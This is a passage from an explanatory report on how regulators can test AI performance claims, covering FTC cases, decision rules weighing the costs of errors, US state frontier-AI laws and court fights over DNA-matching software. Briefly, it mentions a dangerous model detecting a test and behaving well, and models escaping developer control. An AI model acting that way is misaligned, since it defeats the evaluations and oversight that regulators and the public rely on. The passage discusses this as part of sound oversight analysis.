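Monitoring is usually the most expensive check, because it lasts as long as the system is on the market. It is also the only check that covers the real users, staff and conditions. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit conclusion list the assumptions it depends on, and lapse automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true. They would combine occasional deep reviews with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and with automated checks on anything that changes quickly.

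Job records cover only the people employers hired, so a regulator could require employers to have recruiters read a random sample of the applications the screening tool rejected. Suppose employers put 10,000 applications a month through the tool, with the same mix and error rates as in the company's test. The tool would reject 9,300 people, of whom 400 (4.3%) would be suitable. A monthly sample of 200 rejected applications would contain about nine suitable people, which is compatible with a true share of about 2% to 8%. After six months, the combined sample of 1,200 would narrow that range to roughly 3% to 6%.

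A sudden jump would therefore show up within a month or two, but a slow decline would take much longer. The recruiters could also undo some errors by offering interviews to the suitable people they found. None of the earlier checks can do this, but the sample would reach only about nine of the 400 each month.

### Penalties for unsupported accuracy claims

Regulators can also act against a performance claim without testing the system. US consumer law requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it, so the FTC can ask for the evidence and bring a case if there isn't enough. It brought such a case against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when its accuracy was allegedly 53%.

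The FTC's case against IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software, shows how a standing sealed test can help a regulator check a developer's claims. IntelliVision advertised one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and no racial or gender bias. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that it had no adequate evidence for either claim. According to the complaint, the programs it had submitted to NIST's test were not among the hundred best, and their error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. The FTC also alleged that the company had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people and variants of those images, not on millions of faces as it had said. The final order of January 2025 forbids the company from misrepresenting the software's accuracy or bias and requires competent and reliable testing before it makes claims about either.

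Texas brought a similar case over medical software. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a tool that uses generative AI to summarise patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that a model generates. In September 2024 the state's attorney general announced a settlement after an investigation found that the figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing. For five years, the company must explain what any such figure means and how it calculated the figure, or have an independent auditor substantiate it. Pieces must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products.

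The claim should have looked doubtful from the start. By the rule of three, showing that severe hallucinations occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries requires checking about 300,000 summaries and finding none. If a clinician needed five minutes for each summary, the checking would take 25,000 hours. An official can do this calculation for any very low error rate and ask the developer who checked the outputs.

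None of the three companies had to pay a fine. A company that breaks an FTC order can face civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, so the orders may deter a second false claim, but they do little to deter the first. The FTC has sometimes obtained money for an unsupported claim. In 2025, for example, accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over its claim that an AI tool could make any website meet accessibility guidelines.

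Regulators can also reverse their orders. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool wrote customer reviews, after the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of orders that unduly burden AI innovation. The case was about fake reviews, not accuracy, but it shows that a company under an order may be able to wait for a change of policy.

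## How much evidence the stakes of a decision call for

An official can't run every check on every submission, and the best guide to how many to run is the harm a mistake would do. A self-test may be enough for a tool that sorts holiday photos but not for one that sets insulin doses, even if both developers tested equally well.

### The decision rule

An official who accepts a false performance claim causes a loss, *L*. With the screening tool, for example, suitable applicants lose interviews. Rejecting a true claim causes a loss, *R*, because employers go without a useful tool and the developer loses sales. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, given all the evidence so far.

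1. If the official accepts the claim, it is false with probability 1 − *p*, so the average loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*.
2. If the official rejects it, it is true with probability *p*, so the average loss is *p* × *R*.
3. Accepting is better when (1 − *p*) × *L* is smaller than *p* × *R*, which rearranges to

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *R*).

If accepting a false claim would do as much harm as rejecting a true one, the claim only has to be more likely true than false. If accepting a false claim would do four times as much harm, the official needs to be 80% sure the claim is true, and if it would do nineteen times as much, 95% sure.

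### What a pass adds

Suppose 70% of the screening tools that reach a regulator are sound, meaning that they perform as claimed, and that a sound tool passes 95% of the time whoever runs the test. An unsound tool passes a self-test 30% of the time, because its developer can choose the cases and try again. It passes an independent test only 5% of the time. For 1,000 tools, the results would be:

| | Pass a self-test | Pass an independent test |
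|---|---|---|
| 700 sound tools | 665 | 665 |
| 300 unsound tools | 90 | 15 |
| Share of passes that are sound | 88% | 98% |

A passed self-test is therefore enough when *L* is four times *R*, but the official would need an independent test when *L* is nineteen times *R*. In this example, a self-test is enough until *L* reaches about 7.4 times *R* (665 / 90), and an independent test is enough until *L* reaches about 44 times *R* (665 / 15).

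The rule covers only the evidence in hand, but an official may be able to order more. Suppose *R* is $1 million and *L* is $4 million. The official would be right to accept a tool on a passed self-test alone. But for every 1,000 tools tested, requiring independent tests instead would keep another 75 unsound tools off the market and avoid losses of $300 million, or $300,000 per tool tested. An independent test is still worth ordering if its extra cost, including the cost of delay, is less than $300,000.

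### When the guesses change

The inputs to this example are guesses, and most of them would be guesses in practice too. Changing one input at a time shows which ones affect the result most.

| Change to the example | Sound, after passing a self-test | Sound, after passing an independent test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 98% |
| 50% of tools are sound to begin with | 76% | 95% |
| 90% of tools are sound to begin with | 97% | 99% |
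| Unsound tools pass the self-test 10% of the time | 96% | 98% |
| Unsound tools pass the self-test 60% of the time | 79% | 98% |
| Unsound tools pass the independent test 20% of the time | 88% | 92% |
| Sound tools pass either test only 80% of the time | 86% | 97% |

The sound tools' pass rate barely affects how strong a pass is as evidence, though a low rate keeps more good tools off the market. The starting share and the unsound tools' pass rate matter much more. A tool just below the threshold could realistically have a 60% pass rate if its developer may submit the best of five samples. A self-test then provides slightly too little evidence even when *L* is only four times *R*. If the developer has to register its plan and report every run, the pass rate might drop to 10%, and a self-test would provide enough evidence even when *L* is nineteen times *R*. Strict rules on self-testing could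 therefore make outside testing unnecessary for some products.

A regulator can replace some of the guesses with data by having independent testers check a random sample of the tools that passed self-tests. In the original example, about 16 in 100 would fail, including four or five sound tools that failed by chance. If 40 in 100 failed, the regulator would know that its assumptions were too optimistic.

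The starting share of sound tools can also fall, because developers submit more bad products when those products can easily pass the test, as in Tetenov's model. If a regulator announces that it will accept self-tests because 70% of tools are sound, the share may then fall below 70%.

*L* and *R* are partly value judgements, since people disagree about how many hours of recruiters' time are worth one lost interview. An official who writes down the ratio at least gives others a specific figure to dispute. Dividing tools into sound and unsound also oversimplifies, because a tool that narrowly misses its claimed sensitivity does much less harm than one that misses it by 30 points.

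### Severity, scale, reversibility and time

*L* depends on how much harm each error does, how many errors there are and how long they continue before someone stops them. Suppose a hospital tool warns of sepsis, and rejecting it would mean another six months of testing. If a sound tool would prevent two deaths a month, *R* is 12 deaths. Suppose also that an unsound tool would lead to four extra deaths a month because staff trust it. If the hospitals notice and withdraw it after a year, *L* is 48 deaths, four times *R*. If nobody notices for 57 months, *L* is 228 deaths, nineteen times *R*.

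The tool and the severity of its errors are the same in both cases, but the official needs to be 80% sure in the first and 95% sure in the second. The long use of Epic's first sepsis model suggests that slow withdrawal is a realistic worry.

A regulator can therefore reduce *L* instead of asking for more evidence. It could approve the tool for three hospitals at first, or require a monthly review of deaths. If reviewers caught the problem within three months, *L* would be 12 deaths, the same as *R*, and under the rule the regulator would approve a tool that was only slightly more likely to be sound than unsound. Many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. They can still use the rule by giving the deaths in *L* more weight.

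If 100 hospitals use the tool instead of one, *L* and *R* both grow a hundredfold, and the required probability stays the same. But an independent test costs roughly the same for 100 hospitals as for one, so a regulator has much more reason to order the test for a widely used product.

The stakes depend partly on whether the harm and the decision can be reversed. An employer can interview a wrongly rejected applicant next month, if someone finds the error, but a hospital can't undo a death. A regulator that rejects a claim can usually accept it later, so *R* is mostly the harm from delay. Accepting a claim can be harder to reverse, particularly if the developer releases the model's weights for anyone to download.

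### When the developer's own test is enough

Few regulators will do this calculation for every file. More often, lawmakers sort uses into classes in advance, as the EU does with its list of high-risk uses. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose criteria for deciding which systems need a licensed outside body to assess them. The November paper asks lawmakers to consider:

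- how severe the potential harm is and whether anyone can reverse it
- how many people the system affects and how vulnerable they are
- how autonomously it acts
- whether it uses sensitive data
- how far people can contest its decisions
- whether existing authorities can already assess it independently

An official would first ask whether the system needs an evaluation for this particular use, and then whether an outside body has to do it. Kalkar and colleagues accept that a developer's own testing, or evidence that the system meets existing rules for its sector, is sometimes enough. The answer depends on the use, so the same model might need an outside evaluation for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails.

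Most of these criteria affect *L*. Autonomy raises it because nobody checks the output before it takes effect, while existing oversight lowers it if the authority finds errors early. But the paper gives no weights or cut-offs, so two regulators could apply its list to the screening tool and reach opposite conclusions. Rough figures for *L*, *R* and the pass rates would at least show where they disagreed.

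Kalkar and colleagues also want each finding to apply only to the version and use that the outside body examined, and they would let lawmakers decide which risks justify intervention. All four researchers belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, whose field would grow if governments adopted the proposal. Their view that many systems don't need an outside evaluation is more credible because it goes against that interest.

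### What stricter evidence costs

The first drawback of requiring stricter evidence is delay. If the sepsis tool is sound, six more months of testing would mean 12 deaths that it could have prevented. Because the patients' families will never know that a tool could have helped, these deaths are harder to see than the harm from a bad tool, so officials may be tempted to set *R* too low. Kalkar and colleagues cite a poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if that slowed development. This suggests that the public would accept some delay, but it doesn't show how much.

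Outside tests also take a larger share of revenue from small firms. A $200,000 test would take 20% of the yearly revenue of a company that earns $1 million, but 0.04% for a company that earns $500 million. Requiring an outside test for every screening tool could therefore leave employers with only a few large vendors, and *R* should include the loss of good tools from small vendors. Under the November proposal, companies would pay into a common fund on a sliding scale, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Small firms would pay less, but someone else would have to cover the rest of the cost of their tests.

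Lawmakers can instead exempt small companies, but a company's revenue is a poor guide to the harm its product can do. A ten-person firm's screening tool could reject as many applicants as a large vendor's. When California's legislature passed its law on advanced models in 2025, it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, but it also found that their models might pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation.

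The pool of qualified evaluators is also small and overlaps heavily with the staff of leading AI companies and the evaluators they hire, according to research that Kalkar and colleagues cite. If every product needed an independent test, new firms would probably enter the market, and some would be careless. If unsound tools then passed independent tests 20% of the time, a pass would make the official in the example only 92% sure that a tool was sound, which is no longer enough when *L* is nineteen times *R*. Regulators should therefore save outside testers for the products where *L* is largest compared with *R*.

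### Claims that a catastrophe will not happen

The rule is hardest to apply to the most capable general-purpose models, because their developers claim that something rare and terrible will not happen. Laws in California, New York and Illinois define a catastrophic risk, in nearly identical words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that results from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

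A very large possible loss makes the required probability very high. Suppose a developer claims that its model has practically no chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. Suppose also that the chance is 1 in 100 a year if the claim is false. Accepting a false claim for a year would lead to 10,000 deaths on average. If holding the model back for that year would lead to ten deaths through lost medical benefits, *L* is 1,000 times *R*, and the regulator needs to be 99.9% sure. Even a regulator that began 95% sure would be only 99.7% sure after the model passed the independent test in the earlier example.

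That example also depends on knowing how often an unsound system passes. Nobody has a set of models known to be catastrophic on which to measure that rate. A dangerous model might also detect the test and behave well. Waiting for real-world evidence doesn't help either, since by the rule of three, showing that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 years of use without a disaster.

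Developers therefore divide the claim into parts that they can test more often, such as whether a model has a dangerous ability and whether its safeguards prevent misuse. The evidence for each part has limits. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because their capabilities were limited, but the next model may be more capable. If testers of a model's safeguards try 3,000 times to get help with a weapon and never succeed, they have shown a success rate below 1 in 1,000, provided that real attackers try the same things. At that rate, up to 1,000 of a million attempts could still succeed.

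One response is to make refusal the default. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approval regulation for the most advanced models, under which a company could not release a model until a regulator had approved it on the evidence of experiments. The scheme follows the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies types of aircraft:

1. Before training a model with more than a set amount of computation, the company obtains permission from the regulator. It submits a timeline, a forecast of the model's abilities and proof of its security measures.
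2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the company plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator sets the conditions for its release and for safety measures afterwards.

The proposal acknowledges two serious obstacles: it is hard to write a complete list of requirements and to design reliable experiments for them. Without both a complete list and reliable experiments, the regulator would have to approve models on weak evidence or refuse them all. An approval scheme would still improve on the present position, because a developer that couldn't make its case would have to wait.

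The aviation precedent is also less reassuring than it looks. *Certified Safe* counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and its publication in 2024. That figure excludes the 346 people killed in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The FAA had certified that aircraft after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees. Aircraft engineers can also estimate failure rates from decades of accidents and component tests, but AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes.

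### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 don't require developers to get approval before releasing a model. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The texts are in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) (an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

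A developer of that size must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model is dangerous. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outsiders were involved. It must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

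| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Who assesses catastrophic risk | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
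| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

None of the three states sets a pass mark for catastrophic risk or specifies how sure a developer must be. All three forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An attorney general could therefore punish a developer that lied about a test result much more easily than one that sincerely drew a confident conclusion from thin evidence. The maximum penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

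Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act required a third-party audit, but lawmakers dropped it from the final version along with the higher fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Illinois is the only one of the three states to require such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first meets the size threshold if that is later.

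The Illinois audit works like this:

1. The developer hires an auditor with experience of specialists in the safety of advanced models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
2. The developer gives the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.
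3. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with its duties, explains any material deviations, assesses its internal controls, and discloses the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

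In this compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer published and followed its framework, and the law doesn't require any test of a model. If the framework is weak, a developer with a dangerous model could pass almost as easily as one with a safe model. Suppose 90% of developers with safe models pass and 80% of those with dangerous models do. If a regulator put the probability that a model is safe at 70% before the audit, a pass would raise it to only 72%. The audit is more useful for confirming that the developer ran the tests it described.

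The Act also guarantees officials access only to the redacted report. The auditor could see evidence that a conclusion about risk was poorly supported, but the officials who enforce the law might never read it.

### For and against compulsory outside assessment

Josephine Schwab (2026), in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, argues that New York's approach rewards developers for promising little. A developer breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, so a cautious company will write a framework that is easy to follow. Josephine Schwab wants accredited outsiders to do four things:

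- check that the developer follows its framework
- repeat its tests of what the model can do
- try to break the safeguards
- judge whether the framework is adequate for the risks

Illinois requires only the first of these. The fourth would do the most to close the loophole, but according to the article, there is no authoritative standard yet for judging a framework.

The article's historical cases support the need for independent assessors more clearly than the need for outside ones. Boeing's own employees helped certify the 737 MAX. But Enron, the energy company that hid its condition with false accounts, had an outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, which also earned consulting fees from it. Outside agencies also issued the ratings that misled investors before the 2008 financial crisis. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.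 Illinois also lets developers choose and pay their auditors.

An older case shows that what a test checks can matter more than who runs it. *Certified Safe* recounts that in 1937 the control laboratory at the drug company S.E. Massengill cleared a liquid medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained diethylene glycol, a poison, and killed more than 100 people. An outside laboratory was the first to test it for toxicity, but Massengill's own chemists could have done so before it went on sale. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

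The best argument against compulsory assessment today is that the methods aren't ready. Nobody yet accredits AI evaluators, and an auditor without a reliable test for catastrophic risk may produce a report that the public mistakes for proof of safety. Outside access is also a security risk, since a leak could expose a model's weights or instructions for misusing it. Developers would have to hold back a sound model while they waited for one of the few auditors.

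These objections are stronger against a rule that makes release depend on an outsider's verdict than against a rule that gives outsiders access. Josephine Schwab would write the duty into law first and settle the standards afterwards. Kalkar and colleagues would start with what evaluators can already verify and add requirements as methods improve. They would also let an evaluator report that the evidence is insufficient. Their plan is better because auditors could start finding gaps in developers' evidence without having to certify that a model is safe. When *L* is very large, a finding of insufficient evidence is also a good reason for a regulator to delay a release, if it has the power to do so.

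States have also tried voluntary schemes. In September 2026 California created an official designation for independent verifiers, but didn't require developers to use them. Connecticut is planning a pilot that gives developers a reason to take part, because companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits.

Congress may replace the state rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that a safety group criticised as too weak. Under the draft, licensed verifiers would audit the most advanced models twice a year and could be sued only for wilful misconduct. An auditor who can't be sued for carelessness has less to lose by being lenient. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to impose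 a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state laws.

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to undergo an outside assessment every six months. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Its support weakens the argument that large developers couldn't cope with such assessments. Illinois will let developers follow a federal law instead of its own only if that law requires equivalent audits. But Congress could override the Illinois law, and if it did so before 2028, the state's first audits might never take place.

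## Testing systems whose decisions are open to dispute

Two systems whose mistakes do equal harm can still need different evidence, because a decision can be open to dispute in two ways. People may disagree about the right answer, as two teachers might over the grade for an essay. Or the person affected may be able to challenge the decision, as a driver can appeal against a parking fine. The two don't always go together. The driver can appeal even though whether the car was in the bay is a matter of fact, and a student may have no way to appeal against a grade that half the school's teachers would have raised.

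When people disagree about the right answer, the reference labels are less reliable, and a high score may only show that a system shares the labellers' opinions. A right to challenge decisions can reduce the harm from errors, which a regulator weighs when deciding how much evidence to require. But it helps only people who know about the decision and can show that it was wrong. The screening tool rejected 40 suitable applicants in its test. If a tenth of such applicants found out and challenged the decision, and half of those challenges succeeded, two in 40 would get an interview.

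### When raters disagree

Suppose a large panel of recruiters reads 1,000 applications. They all agree on 700, and on each of the other 300 they split 60 to 40. A tool that always gives the majority's answer scores 100% if the developer uses the majority verdict as the reference label. But if an employer picks one recruiter at random for each application, the tool will agree with that recruiter on all of the 700 and on 60% of the 300:

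(700 + 0.6 × 300) / 1,000 = 88%.

No tool that gives one answer per application can score above 88% on this measure. Two recruiters picked at random would agree on about 86% of applications, because on a disputed one they agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%.

The screening company used a third method, testing its tool only on applications on which two recruiters agreed. With this panel, two recruiters would agree on 156 of the 300 disputed applications, and on 48 of those they would both hold the minority view. On a test set built this way, the same tool would score 94%.

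| Reference label | Applications in the test | Score of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the panel | 1,000 | 100% |
| One recruiter picked at random | 1,000 | 88% |
| Two recruiters, keeping only cases on which they agree | 856 | 94% |

All three scores are correct. The official needs to know which method the developer used and how many cases it dropped, because the employer will receive the disputed applications too.

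It also matters which raters disagree. If the 60% are recruiters and the 40% are senior nurses, the tool matches the recruiters every time but the nurses on only 70% of applications. The 88% average doesn't show that the tool matches the recruiters in every dispute. A developer can show this by keeping each rater's answer, describing who the raters were, and reporting results separately for agreed and disputed cases. It could also have the tool send disputed cases to a person.

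Some disagreement between raters is error. A tired recruiter may overlook a qualification, and will change the verdict when a colleague points it out. If raters still disagree after seeing the same information and discussing it, hiring more of them would measure a 60–40 split more precisely, but someone would still have to decide whose view should count.

### An eye disease and an applicant's diligence

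Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and doctors can see it in photographs of the back of the eye. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) uses software that detects the disease as an example of a system that can be tested well. The disease has a clinical definition and visible signs, and a 2016 study found that software detected it with high sensitivity and specificity, judged against ophthalmologists' readings. Ophthalmologists sometimes disagree about a photograph, but they can take a better one or examine the patient. The study supports using the software to detect the disease in photographs, but a clinic that wants to use it to decide who gets treatment needs further evidence.

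Their contrasting example is a hiring system that predicts how long people will stay in a job. An employer gets a low forecast for an applicant, takes it as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the application. The employer has moved from past employees' records to a forecast for the applicant, then to a claim about the applicant's character, and then to a decision. Accurate forecasts support only the first step. People also leave jobs because of low pay, bad managers or better offers.

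More data of the same kind can't fix this. Let *o* stand for everything the employer records, including who left, and *z* for the hidden trait. Any account of how the two are related can be written as

*p*(*o*, *z*) = *p*(*o*) × *q*(*z* | *o*),

where *p*(*o*) is how often each record occurs and *q*(*z* | *o*) is the assumed probability of the trait given that record. Adding up over all values of *z* gives *p*(*o*) again, whatever *q* is. So if 100 employees left within a year, one manager may assume that 90 of them lacked diligence and another that only ten did, and both accounts fit the records perfectly. A tool that predicted every departure would fit both too. To choose between them, the employer needs a different kind of evidence, such as a direct test of how carefully people work, or a justified assumption that rules one account out.

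Missing information can also exaggerate the importance of something the employer does measure. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a university that predicts students' performance from test scores and ignores the quality of their schools. If both matter, the apparent effect of a test point is

true effect + effect of schooling × (covariance of scores and schooling / variance of scores).

Suppose each test point adds 0.5 to a student's final mark, each step up in school quality adds 2, and the ratio in brackets is 0.25. A test point will then appear to add 1 mark, twice its true effect. The university may still predict marks accurately, but if it concludes that a low scorer has little capacity to learn, it may reject a student whose real disadvantage was a poor school.

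### The Validity Case

Mukundan and colleagues propose that an institution should have to justify each claim it uses to make an important decision about a person. The institution would answer seven questions in a written justification, which they call a Validity Case. A hospital that wanted to use the forecast of who will stay might answer them like this.

| Question | What the hospital would have to show |
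|---|---|
| What claim will support the decision? | That an applicant for a nursing post is likely to leave within a year |
| Do the observations support that meaning? | How it counted dismissals, and people hired less than a year ago |
| What could undermine the inference? | Whether night shifts, pay or particular managers explain the departures |
| Why does the evidence apply here? | Why records of people it hired tell it anything about people it used to reject |
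| What reliance is justified? | That using the forecast leads to better hiring than the practical alternatives |
| Who must answer a challenge? | A named person who can examine the evidence and change the decision |
| When must reliance change? | Which events, such as a new version or a pay rise, require a new test |

An assessor then reaches one of four findings, each with a consequence:

1. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it.
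2. If the claim is meaningful but the evidence is too weak, the institution must find more, narrow the use or hold off.
3. If the evidence supports a limited use, the institution may make that use and no other, with monitoring.
4. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must stop relying on it and reconsider past decisions.

In the hiring example, the employer would have to stop describing low scorers as lacking diligence, including in the reasons it gives applicants and in its guidance to managers. It also couldn't reject people automatically until it had evidence that the forecast works for all applicants and that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment. A randomised trial could provide some of that evidence without settling anything about diligence, because it would compare the results of two hiring policies.

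The proposal puts the burden of proof on the institution, because an applicant can correct a wrong date in an employment record but can hardly prove that they are diligent. Mukundan and colleagues base this duty on a 2017 judgment in which India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right. They make their own argument for extending that right from the collection of information to the conclusions drawn from it. The EU AI Act already contains parts of this idea, since it requires developers of high-risk systems to consider what their data are supposed to measure.

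Nobody has yet tested whether the procedure improves decisions. The paper sets no universal accuracy threshold and states that a completed form provides no assurance by itself. The assessor's verdict is also a matter of judgement, so experts may disagree about it. Before adopting the scheme, a regulator could give the same 50 Validity Cases to several assessors and measure how often they agree.

### Whether human judgement does better

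The obvious objection is that people make the same unsupported inference. An interviewer who sees two short jobs on a CV and concludes that the applicant is unreliable has no better evidence than the tool, and rarely has to justify the conclusion in writing. If regulators require a Validity Case only for software, employers may go back to untested interviews, which could leave applicants worse off.

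Mukundan and colleagues accept much of this. They want human procedures to receive equal scrutiny, and point out that interviews and work samples also need validation. But an employer with a vacancy has to choose someone, and if it had to avoid every method that lacks strong evidence, it might have none left. The proposal therefore works better as a limit on what employers may claim, combined with a comparison of the available methods. An employer could use the best-supported method it has without telling anyone that they lack diligence.

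Many employers can use the same tool, which is also a reason to examine software more closely. Suppose ten recruiters at ten hospitals each independently miss 40% of suitable applicants. The chance that all ten reject the same suitable person is 0.4^10, or about 1 in 10,000. If all ten hospitals instead use the screening tool, which also misses 40% but always gives the same answer to the same application, the chance is 40%. Real recruiters share some prejudices, so the true gap is smaller. However, software is easier to test. An official can give a tool the same application twice under different names, while a recruiter would probably notice the repetition.

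### DNA-matching software and its source code

Criminal defendants have stronger rights to challenge evidence than job applicants do, so courts have examined developers' tests in unusual detail. In April 2017, two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police found a revolver and a ski mask along the route that one suspect, Corey Pickett, had taken. Some of the DNA samples were unsuitable for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company whose program TrueAllele linked Pickett to the revolver and the mask.

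TrueAllele estimates which people's DNA could have produced a mixture. It reports a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the mixture if the suspect contributed to it, divided by the probability of seeing it if an unrelated person did instead. A ratio of 1,000 means the mixture is 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed. This ratio is not the odds of guilt, because the suspect may have touched the object innocently and the jury has other evidence to weigh.

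The court had to decide whether scientists generally accepted the method. The prosecution relied on 36 validation studies that Cybergenetics, police laboratories or both had carried out, according to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder and the prosecution's expert witness, had written six of those and advised on the seventh. The civil rights group Upturn said the version used against Pickett was newer than every study the prosecution cited.

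The defence wanted the source code to check whether the program did what the studies described. Cybergenetics offered to let the defence's expert inspect it under supervision. The expert could take only handwritten notes, couldn't run the code, and would automatically owe $1 million for any breach of the terms. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, and Perlin estimated that reading them all would take about eight and a half years.

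In February 2021 the appeal judges ordered the trial judge to give the defence the code and its testing records under a protective order, which forbids anyone who sees them from sharing them. A defendant must first show a particular need for the material. The judges cited the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program that New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions. The program had passed several validation studies, but after a federal judge released its code, reviewers found an undisclosed step that dropped some of the DNA data from the calculation.

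The judges' other main example, errors in a rival program, STRmix, that affected 60 cases, is weaker because they acknowledged that testing, not reading the code, had first revealed the errors. STRmix (2021) complained that some of what the court had heard about it was incorrect. Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) reports that the prosecutors asked the judges to reconsider and also argued that the ruling relied on incorrect information.

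### A different answer in federal court

In March 2026 a federal appeals court accepted TrueAllele evidence without giving the defence the source code. Police had found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's identity card, and TrueAllele reported a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Bove (2026) wrote for the court that the method was "reliable enough" for a jury to hear about, and that cross-examination was the proper way to challenge it.

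Anderson's lawyers received much more material than Pickett's. They got the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, a computer running TrueAllele and about 27,000 DNA profiles from a university laboratory, so they could run their own tests. Cybergenetics had also run the evidence through five unaffiliated programs and got similar ratios. That makes an error specific to TrueAllele less likely, though Cybergenetics ran the comparison itself.

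The two courts also answered different questions. The New Jersey judges decided what a defendant may see before a court rules on the science, while the judges in Anderson's case decided whether prosecutors had shown that the method was reliable. They held that a reliability hearing is not a way to obtain documents. Most courts have admitted TrueAllele, and Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) counts more than fifty such rulings. But the New Jersey judges had warned that earlier courts relied heavily on one another and on Perlin's own studies, so the number of rulings overstates the independent evidence.

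Likelihood ratios are hard to test partly because they have no true value to be checked against. A laboratory can compare a breathalyser reading with a blood test, but nobody can measure the correct ratio for a mixture of DNA. Testers can make mixtures from known people and count how often the program includes someone who didn't contribute. Perlin's study with Virginia's forensic laboratory found a rate of 0.005%. For Anderson's result, he estimated an error rate of about 1 in 146 trillion. No test could confirm a figure like that by counting. Even if the 27,000 profiles all came from different people and none falsely matched, the rule of three would only put the false-match rate below about 1 in 9,000. The much smaller estimate therefore depends on the statistical model and the code that implements it.

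A defendant therefore needs to be able to run the program on new mixtures, and to examine the code if the results depend on anything those tests can't check. Anderson's lawyers argued that software averages six errors per 1,000 lines. At that rate, TrueAllele would have about 1,000 errors, but this doesn't show that any of them changes a result, and the court wasn't persuaded.

A sound program can also be used on an unsuitable sample. In 2025 a federal judge in New York excluded DNA evidence in another case, *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, summarised by NACDL, a US association of criminal defence lawyers. Six relatives had used the comforter that investigators tested, which made the DNA mixture unusually hard to interpret. The judge found gaps in the laboratory's capabilities, and prosecutors had not given it the facts it needed.

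### Proposed Rule 707

In both TrueAllele cases, an expert testified about the software and could be questioned. US federal courts have no clear rule for AI output that a party presents without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who presents a face recognition result but only pressed a button and doesn't know how the system works. Rule 702 already requires a party to show that its expert's methods are reliable. The committee's proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to AI output offered without an expert.

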